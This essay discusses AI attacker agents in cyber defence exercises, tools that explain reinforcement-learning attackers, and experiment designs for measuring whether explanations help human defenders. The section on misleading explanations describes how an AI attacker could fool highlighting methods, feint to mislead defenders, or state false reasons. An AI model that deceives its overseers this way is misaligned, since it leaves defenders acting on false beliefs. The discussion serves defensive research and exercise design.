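Defenders in a live exercise have to deal with an attack already under way, whereas auditors can question a model for hours without losing anything. Defenders also have to pick out the attacker's moves among routine traffic and false alarms. Two exercises in autumn 2026 used AI agents, programs that choose tools and plan their own next steps.

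### Crossed Swords and Standoff

CCDCOE, which runs Locked Shields, also runs an exercise called Crossed Swords. More than 250 people from over 40 countries joined the latest edition in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*). The exercise brought AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak programme into training for offensive operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes Daybreak as a way to give trusted defenders advanced models for authorised security work, such as investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month. This was presumably Crossed Swords.

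The participants were therefore learning to use AI agents, which is different from learning to beat them. Some may also have defended against the agents, since *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (Estonian World, 2025) reports that the previous year's exercise trained people in both defence and attack. But in their summaries, Kovacs and Tucker mention no explanations of an AI attacker and no measure of what defenders learned.

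Slides by the directors of the 2025 exercise at NATO CCDCOE describe a more modest use of AI, to find and compile information. The AI produced in seconds what would have taken people hours, but an expert had to check the output for errors and gaps. An AI-written explanation of an attack would need the same check, and a team under attack may have nobody free to do it.

*ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an account of the Standoff exercise by its organiser, the security company Positive Technologies. Teams from banks, government, retail, telecoms and other sectors spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and by AI agents. They had to reconstruct each attack from the entry point to the target and work out whether a person or an AI was behind it.

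The judges scored the investigations for technical accuracy and for the damage the attack could do to the business. They gave more weight to complete evidence after a leak of personal data and to speed after a disruption of equipment. The winning team, NullSec, preserved the most profit for its virtual business. Another team, beCloud, won a prize for identifying the sources of attacks most accurately.

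Antipov does not give beCloud's accuracy, so the prize doesn't show how well people can recognise an AI attacker. Antipov also mentions no explanations of the agents' choices and no measure of whether the defenders improved. A team could correctly attribute a finished attack to an AI without knowing where it would strike next.

AI attackers vary greatly in strength. In a September test that Antipov also mentions, only 33 of 310 AI agents completed the full training attack, but the best models are far stronger. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range the UK's AI Security Institute had built (a cyber range is a network of virtual machines for practising attacks and defence).

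### Five people on a cyber range

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) scored people and programs on the same defensive task. The study used a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which has hosted national and international exercises since 2008. The network had 37 machines, and simulated employees sent emails, opened files and set off false alarms.

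The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that combines machine-learning models with hand-written rules. With nobody defending, Lore took about two hours to reach its goals, so each session lasted two hours. A defender who spent ten minutes reading an explanation would use a twelfth of that time, and a faster attacker would leave the defender less time to read.

Lore had two settings. In the "guided" setting, it ignored machines not on the fastest route to the payroll server. In the "exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly, had more kinds of attack available and captured more machines. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

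Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost for each 30-second step was:

cost = Σ (C + I) over captured machines + Σ A over machines the defender had shut down

The penalty for disconnecting a machine was half the penalty for shutting it down. The payroll server had ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so the penalty was 7 per step while the attacker controlled it and 5 per step while it was switched off. Shutting it down for an hour (120 steps) because of a false alarm would bring a penalty of 120 × 5 = 600.

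Five people with experience analysing computer logs took part, three against Guided and two against Exploratory. They worked from a dashboard of alerts and sent commands through a simple web form. Each automated defender played about 30 sessions across all the test conditions. This table shows the average total cost, with the standard deviation, when simulated employees were active. A lower cost is better.

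| Defender | Guided | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,956 ± 564 | 2,875 ± 365 |
| Nobody (no action taken) | 2,883 ± 117 | 10,875 ± 546 |
| Learned policy, trained with false alarms | 5,812 ± 694 | 8,597 ± 4,745 |
| Fixed rule: act on every observed attack step | 9,525 ± 929 | 12,157 ± 1,467 |
| Learned policy, trained without false alarms | 13,205 ± 1,569 | 14,270 ± 1,181 |

Against Exploratory, people reduced the attack's damage by about 9,100 compared with no defence, and their countermeasures cost about 1,100. Against Guided, they reduced the damage by about 740 but spent about 815 on countermeasures, so they did no better than with no defence.

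These averages are uncertain because they come from so few people. For the three people who faced Guided, a 95% interval calculated from their scores is about 1,560 to 4,360. For the two who faced Exploratory, the upper limit is about 6,150, still well below the score for doing nothing. An interval based on two people depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, but the advantage is large enough to be believable.

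Nyberg and colleagues attribute people's low costs to their skill at avoiding false alarms. When simulated employees were active, the best learned policy's cost against Guided rose by about 80%. Explanations might also help a defender avoid false alarms by showing which alerts fit the attacker's plan. Someone who knew that Guided was heading for payroll could protect a few machines on that route and leave the rest running. The experiment did not test this, because nobody saw an explanation. The paper also reports only one score per person, so it doesn't measure learning.

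Lore malfunctioned for part of the project. Nyberg and colleagues at first thought their automated defenders were blocking it, and discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. Organisers of an exercise could make the same mistake and credit an explanation with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

### What the tool by Goel and colleagues extracts

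Goel and colleagues built a tool that records how an attacker changes during training. It tracks the attacker's estimates for each action, which experiences change those estimates most, and when the attacker's choices narrow. Most explanation methods start from the finished policy instead.

One of their test networks is a chain of 22 machines that alternate between Linux and Windows. Early in training, the attacker favoured several actions, including cracking a password vault on Linux machines and connecting to other machines by remote desktop. By the 35th training episode, cracking the password vault on Windows machines had the highest average estimate. Each Windows vault contains the login for the next Linux machine in the chain.

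A blue team could read this as a warning about passwords stored on Windows machines. It could remove the vaults, change the logins or plant a false password that raises an alarm when used. The team could do any of these without predicting the attacker's exact next move.

The chart would be less useful for predicting that move, because the tool averages each action's estimate over many situations. In an invented example, cracking the vault is worth 90 on a Windows machine and 10 on a Linux machine, while connecting with a known login is worth 40 on Windows and 50 on Linux. The averages are 50 and 45, so the chart ranks cracking the vault first, even though an attacker on a Linux machine would choose to connect.

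The tool also tracks δ, the Q-learning correction before it is multiplied by the learning rate. In the toy network with the file server, suppose the attacker has learned the value of the domain controller but still values the file server at only 10. When it captures the file server and finds that it leads to the domain controller, the correction is δ = 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 90. One version of the training program replays each experience with a frequency proportional to |δ|^0.6, so it would replay this one about 15 times as often as one with a correction of 1. Defenders can therefore use a list of the most frequently replayed experiences to see which discoveries shaped the attack.

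It can also draw attention to noise. In networks of 100 and 500 machines, Goel and colleagues found that many of the large corrections late in training came from short-lived, unstable behaviour. Attackers trained with this kind of replay finished with lower rewards than those trained without it.

Another attacker, trained with a different algorithm on 500 machines, abruptly narrowed its choices between episodes 19 and 25, while its rewards were still improving. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, it favoured one action, connecting to a code-storage service, and its rewards collapsed. Spotting this narrowing early may be the tool's most practical use in an exercise, because organisers could replace a stuck attacker before a blue team wasted a day on it.

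Goel and colleagues rate the tool's diagnostic value as high and that of two common highlighting methods as low. But these are their own ratings, and their comparison treats the tool's output as the ground truth for interpreting the other methods. They have not yet validated the tool with practitioners, so it is still unknown whether it helps a blue team.

### Who can see inside the attacker

The tool requires the attacker's value estimates or action probabilities, and preferably a record of its training. An exercise organiser who trained the attacker has all of these, but the victim of a real attack has only the traces left on the network. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that defenders cannot observe the replay signals of a deployed attacker, but suggest that the patterns could help them decide in advance where to put decoys and monitoring.

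That works only if the real attacker resembles the one in training. Some evidence suggests that different attackers can learn similar habits. In a 12-machine network, attackers trained with two quite different algorithms both came to favour checking whether a target was running Linux. But both had trained on the same network with the same rewards, and a real intruder may have different goals.

Organisers who build a red-team agent on a language model hosted by another company can record its actions and any reasoning it writes down, but they usually can't inspect the model's internal numbers. The agent also doesn't normally keep a separate estimate Q(s, a) for every possible attack. The tool therefore suits attackers trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator better than agents built on models like GPT-6.2 Astra.

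### How an attacker could make its explanation misleading

An explanation can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Nyberg and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate one of their automated defenders, but the tree did not fully represent the defender's policy, because it described particular machines while the policy was meant to work on any network. A blue team given a similar tree for an attacker might prepare for moves the attacker would never make.

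An attacker could also exploit the way a highlighting method works. In the toy network, deleting the stored password to test its importance leaves an odd mismatch, because the records of its use remain. A rigged attacker could detect such mismatches and change its estimates when they appear, making the workstation's unpatched flaw seem to matter most. The blue team would then patch the workstation while the attacker used the password to enter the file server.

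Goel and colleagues cite earlier work showing the weakness behind this example, that people can manipulate methods of this kind into giving misleading explanations. They raise it as a problem with methods that explain single decisions, but don't test whether an attacker could fool their own tool.

Agents that explain themselves in words could give false reasons. In the *Pando* experiments, false reasons drew AI auditors towards irrelevant facts but did not reliably lower their accuracy. These experiments are only indirect evidence about human defenders, because the auditors were not human and the models they audited were not playing against them.

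An attacker might also feint by attacking the workstation for several rounds, waiting for the explanation to describe a preference for workstations, and then attacking the file server. Giving up a few rewards of 10 would be worthwhile if it helped the attacker reach the domain controller, which carries a reward of 100. Reinforcement learning could in principle produce this strategy without anyone designing it, if the attacker kept training against defenders who relied on the explanations. This has not been shown experimentally. The attacker in the game by Aref and colleagues kept no model of the defender, so it could not have planned such a feint.

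Organisers can remove the AI attacker's incentive to feint by freezing its policy before they generate any explanations, so that it can't learn how defenders respond to them. But this makes the exercise less realistic, because a capable opponent would adapt.

### Checking explanations against what the attacker does

Defenders can check an explanation against the attacker's next moves. Suppose an explanation implies a 90% chance that each move will target the file server, but the attacker goes elsewhere three times in a row. If the explanation were right, the chance of this would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so the team should stop relying on it. After-Action Review for AI encourages this kind of check by making people write down a prediction before they see the move.

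Such checks catch errors that show up often. They work less well against an attacker that behaves as explained for ten routine rounds and departs from the explanation only when it reaches a valuable server, because the team notices the change only after the attacker has done the damage.

Acting on an explanation can also make it impossible to check whether it was right. Suppose the blue team reads that the attacker is targeting the domain controller, cuts the route to it and then sees no attack there. The team can't tell whether the defence worked or the explanation was wrong.

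On a cyber range, organisers can check an explanation of the attacker's target by rerunning the attack, which the victim of a real attack can't do. The Swedish range can restore a saved copy of the network, and Lore logs which of its actions succeeded. After the exercise, organisers could return the network to the moment before the team cut the route, leave the route open and run Lore again. They would need to repeat this several times because Lore's choices vary between runs. If Lore usually went for the domain controller, the explanation was probably right about its target.

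## How to measure performance instead of confidence

Organisers can rerun an attack to check whether an explanation was right about the attacker, but this doesn't show whether the explanation helped the people who read it. Asking readers is the easiest way to find out, though in several experiments people's answers had little to do with how well they performed.

### Empty explanations in a chess lesson

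In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave chess puzzles to 108 online workers. In up to ten practice puzzles, an AI assistant recommended the right move whenever someone made a wrong one. One group saw only the recommendation. A placebo group also read an uninformative sentence, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group read an "actionable" explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. Everyone then tried up to five more puzzles without the assistant.

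The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), which rewards speed as well as accuracy.

| | No explanation | Placebo | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

For someone who finds the two correct moves at once, a score of 0.129 means solving the puzzle in 30 seconds, 0.110 means 41 seconds, and 0.102 means 48 seconds.

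In the test, people who had read actionable explanations beat people who had read placebos, which contained no useful information (p = 0.024), but did not reliably beat people who had read nothing. Satisfaction with the assistant was similar in all three groups (p = 0.85), and ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not differ reliably (p = 0.21). During practice, the placebo group scored reliably higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.024), so researchers who measured only practice performance could have recommended the placebos.

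The test scores come from only 70 of the 97 people who took the test, because the researchers left out puzzles that people didn't finish, spent more than five minutes on, or made more than ten mistakes on. If the explanations affected who gave up, comparing the remaining groups is no longer fair.

A larger follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), had similar results. Its 189 participants chose the age at which invented Americans should start drawing their state pension. A typical placebo explanation restated that the best age was the best one, while an actionable explanation might be that someone with a long life ahead gains from waiting. On an unaided test, the average error was 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after none. The advantage of actionable explanations was clear over placebos (p = 0.0025) but less certain over no explanation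 (p = 0.07). The two explanation groups were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

Two other ratings did track performance. People who were more satisfied with the practice section tended to make smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who thought the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). But they had seen their errors before filling in the questionnaire, so they may just have been reporting a result they already knew.

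### Explanations from an adviser

Much more evidence comes from experiments with AI advisers. A blue team has no advice to accept or reject, but these experiments also show how much people's opinions can differ from their results.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran studies with 1,626 people. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words or a short argument.

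Explanations did not reliably improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. As a result, explanations of the AI's top choice lowered accuracy on beer reviews and law questions when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes were easy to spot.

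People still thought better of the AI's assistance when it came with explanations. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the best-liked explanations, which a researcher had written by hand, called the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. For law questions, the same kind of explanation raised the figure from 45% to 63%, with no reliable change in accuracy.

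Preferences can also depend on what people do with the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), an AI judged whether meals in photos were high in fat and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either a set of similar meals or a list of ingredients. When 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, they were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, and 62% preferred the similar meals. When other people had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's advice, 63% preferred the ingredients. Yet they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar meals, answering correctly 63% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 48% with the ingredients.

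Explanations raised overall accuracy in this experiment from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02), but neither the prediction task nor people's preferences would have shown which kind of explanation was safer. People must study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it when they are busy with a real decision. A blue team's predictions could mislead organisers in the same way if nobody also scored its defence.

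In most newer experiments, explanations did little to improve people's accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes. Explanations from a language model did not reliably change their accuracy (p = 0.44), but neutrally worded ones made people follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but then seeing its explanation did not improve their accuracy further (p = 0.96).

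The evidence on confidence is less consistent. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), the confidence of people who classified news with an AI's help rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, while their agreement with the reference answers stayed near 50%. The explanations may not have caused the rise, because people also saw the AI's answer and had a second chance to think. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 without explanations and 5.78 or 5.70 with them. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations of suggested changes to a shift plan, but the explanations didn't make them more confident or more willing to accept the suggestions. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the explanation more and at the plan less.

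Some explanations do improve decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from a quiz question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. The gap between opinion and performance therefore varies between experiments, so organisers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

### What to record

An exercise needs three numbers for each defender. The first is the score in the contest, on a scale wide enough to show differences in skill, unlike the narrow one in the attack game by Aref and colleagues. Organisers could set 0% as the result of doing nothing and 100% as the best result they can achieve themselves when they know the attacker's policy. Against Beeline, a passive defender loses 160 points. If the best defence lost 20 (an invented figure), a defender who lost 55 would score (160 − 55)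 / (160 − 20), or 75%. A defender who did worse than a passive one would score below zero.

Next-move prediction is the share of rounds in which the defender correctly names the machine the attacker will strike. Organisers should ask for predictions only in randomly chosen rounds, because asking may change how people play. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while judging meals, their preferences resembled those of people in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants study the explanations more closely. If defenders score higher in rounds with the question than in those without, part of the benefit comes from being asked to predict.

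The third number is overconfidence, or stated confidence minus accuracy. With each prediction, defenders give the chance that it is right, from 0% to 100%. If two groups both predict correctly half the time, but one states an average confidence of 55% and the other 70%, their overconfidence is 5 and 20 percentage points. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that a slider running from "guessing" to "certain" doesn't measure a probability, so this subtraction wouldn't work with it. It wouldn't work with the seven-point confidence scales in the adviser experiments either.

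An average can also hide bad judgement. Imagine two defenders who each get five of ten predictions right. One states 80% confidence in the right ones and 20% in the wrong ones, and the other does the reverse. Both average 50%, so neither looks overconfident. The Brier score separates them:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The first defender scores 0.04 and the second 0.64, and lower is better.

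### Building the exercise

Trattner's protocol tests what people learn from AI tools that check news claims. Most of it also applies to a cyber exercise, with attackers in place of claims. The version here adds a forecast, an adaptive opponent and deliberate errors.

| Phase | Attacker | What defenders see besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | A, frozen | Nothing |
| Training | A, frozen | Their group's display |
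| Removal | A, frozen | Nothing |
| New opponent | B, frozen | Nothing |
| Adaptive opponent | C, learning during play | Their group's display in half of the rounds |
| Wrong explanations | A, frozen | Their group's display, sometimes wrong |

Everyone first plays without help as a pre-test, and is then randomly assigned a display. In the attack game, keener or more experienced defenders may have chosen the explanations, and random assignment rules this out. Small groups can still differ by chance, but the pre-test lets the organisers see the differences and adjust for them.

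Each of four groups sees a different display: no explanation, a placebo, a forecast, or the same forecast with reasons. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) recommends a baseline without explanations when it is unclear whether they have any effect. The placebo controls for the possibility that people do better merely because they have something to read or feel that the organisers are helping them. It should be as long as the real explanation and true of every move, such as "The attacker chose the action its policy rated highest."

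Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) made placebos another way in *Quality Without Usefulness*, by swapping in explanations written for other cases. Their readers were language models, which became more confident when given an explanation, whether or not it fitted the case, but no more accurate. Against an attacker, a swapped explanation might send the defender to the wrong server, which would make it harmful instead of merely uninformative. The forecast group tests another possibility, that defenders only need to know where the attacker is likely to go. If the group given reasons does no better than the forecast group, the reasons added nothing.

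Testing people over several rounds, and showing them the result of each, could reveal a benefit that a single round would hide, because people need time to learn how to read a display and when to believe it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. When people saw explanations and also learned the right answer after each case, the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by about 0.30 standard deviations. When people saw explanations without that feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. The first estimate is uncertain, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. But showing the outcome of each round takes almost no extra work.

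The groups that saw explanations then play without them, which tests whether defenders scored well only by copying what was on the screen. A second test one or two weeks later, the interval Trattner gives as an example, would show whether what they learned lasts more than a few days.

Defenders who train against attacker A may memorise its route without learning anything more general, so they should then be tested against attacker B, which has different habits. Half of the defenders should instead train against B and be tested against A, because otherwise a drop in the score might only mean that B is harder to beat.

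**An adaptive opponent.** An explanation may help only while the attacker's strategy stays fixed. Attacker C keeps learning, so the display has to reflect its current strategy. Every defender should start against an identical copy of C, but the copies will soon differ because each learns from a different person. A good defender may train a stronger opponent and score worse in later rounds as a result. Organisers can check for this by testing the final copies against one fixed automated defender.

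In the last phase, the organisers make some displays point to the wrong target. An attacker that feints could also cause errors of this kind. Running this phase last keeps false information from spoiling the earlier tests of learning. Suppose defenders score 45 without a display. Those who score 60 with correct explanations and 30 with wrong ones are following the display blindly. Those who score 55 with correct explanations and 45 with wrong ones seem to be checking it, and those who score 45 with both are probably ignoring it. Afterwards, the organisers should tell everyone which explanations were wrong, so that nobody takes a false belief back to work.

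### Separating help from learning

Consider an invented result for the group with full explanations and the control group without any. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Before | During training | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained group | 40 | 55 | 42 |
| Control group | 40 | 45 | 45 |

Both groups started at 40, so their later scores can be compared directly:

help during play = 55 − 45 = +10

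effect on learning = 42 − 45 = −3

The explanations helped while they were on the screen but left people slightly worse at defending without them than practice alone did. The explained group gained 15 points during training and kept 2 afterwards, while the control group gained 5 from practice alone. Someone who looked only at the explained group might conclude that the explanations had taught people something.

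The two effects are also consistent with each other. The explained group's score fell by 13 points when the display disappeared. If its members were already 3 points behind in unaided skill during training, the display was adding 13 points to their score, for a net benefit of 10. Organisers could check this by switching the display off in a few random rounds of training.

People can still gain skill when explanations have a negative effect on learning. To check for this, Trattner suggests adding a comparison group that spends the training phase on something unrelated. If that group scored 38 at the end, training would have raised the explained group's score by 4 points and the control group's by 7. The explanations would then have slowed learning, whereas the three-move rule in the Island Game may have reversed it.

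*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) shows why the control group matters. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed some of them with an AI and then judged new items alone. The AI raised their accuracy by 21% during the discussions, but by the fourth week their accuracy on the new items had fallen by 15.3%. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the AI, did not change significantly. The decline may have happened because people came to depend on the AI, but they may also have become bored, or the later items may have been harder. Everyone used the AI, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

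Explanations could plausibly help a blue team, too, without producing lasting learning. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations considerably improved how well people classified images alongside an AI but did not notably improve their later performance. Whether people learn probably depends on the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people learned more from explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one they were likely to make. A contrast shown after they had decided was not reliably better than an ordinary explanation.

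### How many defenders it takes

The number of people an exercise needs depends on d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

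| Difference d | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |

The pension experiment had exactly 63 people per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 or more.

If individual scores in the invented result have a standard deviation of 10, the explanations help by 1.0 standard deviations during play and harm learning by 0.3. Detecting the help takes only 16 people per group, but detecting the harm takes 175. An exercise with 16 per group would probably detect the help but would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the harm. The organisers might then adopt the explanations without noticing that they impair learning.

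A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two groups are equal. With 63 people per group, the 95% interval around the −3 would run from about −6.5 to +0.5. That includes zero, but also a loss larger than the 5 points the control group gained from practice. Trattner recommends deciding in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, and claiming that two groups are equal only if the whole interval, usually a 90% one, lies within that range.

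Some defenders won't come back for a later test. If 80% return, the organisers need to recruit 219 people to end up with 175. Those who return may be those who enjoyed the exercise or did well in it, so the analysis has to account for dropouts.

The rule gives a starting point for comparing two groups, but the full exercise has four, so 175 people in each makes 700 before anyone drops out. Trattner argues that no single default number suits such trials and recommends simulating the planned exercise instead. More rounds per person make each score more precise, but extra rounds against attacker A can't show that a result holds for other attackers.

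### The shortage of experts

Recruiting 700 experienced cyber defenders may be impossible. Even Locked Shields had only sixteen teams, and each team counts as one defender because its members share one network and one result. With eight teams per group, the exercise could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.4 standard deviations. That estimate is slightly optimistic because the rule is less accurate for very small groups.

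Organisers can get more from each expert by having everyone play both with and without explanations. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the differences in skill between them. The total number needed is then about

N = 15.7 × (1 − ρ) / d²

where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. If ρ is 0.6, a difference of 0.5 takes about 26 people in total, compared with 126 in two separate groups.

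This works well for measuring help during play, but less well for learning, because people can't unlearn an explanation before they play without one. Shymanski and colleagues also warn that practice and fatigue can make the order of the conditions matter. A partial solution is to use two attackers with unrelated habits. Each expert gets explanations for one attacker but not the other, with the choice of attacker and the order both randomized. The experts then face both attackers without help. If they do better against the attacker they had explanations for, they learned something specific about it. This design would miss a general lesson, because that would improve their defence against both attackers.

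Organisers could also pool results from several exercises. Detecting a difference of 0.5 between two groups would take 126 teams, or about eight exercises the size of Locked Shields. That would take one annual exercise eight years, but several national and international exercises could get there much sooner if they used the same attackers and scoring. Each exercise would assign its own teams at random, so that stronger teams or a harder network in one exercise would affect both groups equally. Teams that come to train may not want to be in the control group. The organisers could promise them the explanations after the removal test, but then they could not compare the two groups in later phases.

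Organisers can recruit hundreds of ordinary players online for a simpler game, though novices may respond differently from experts, as they did in Minecraft. Trattner recommends testing professional tools on the relevant professionals. Players of the simpler game can defend four machines instead of a hundred, but they should still have to defend them, because Buçinca and colleagues found that a different explanation can perform best when people do a prediction task instead. If a display beats the placebo and the forecast in the simpler game, organisers can test it on experts against no explanation, which takes two groups instead of four.
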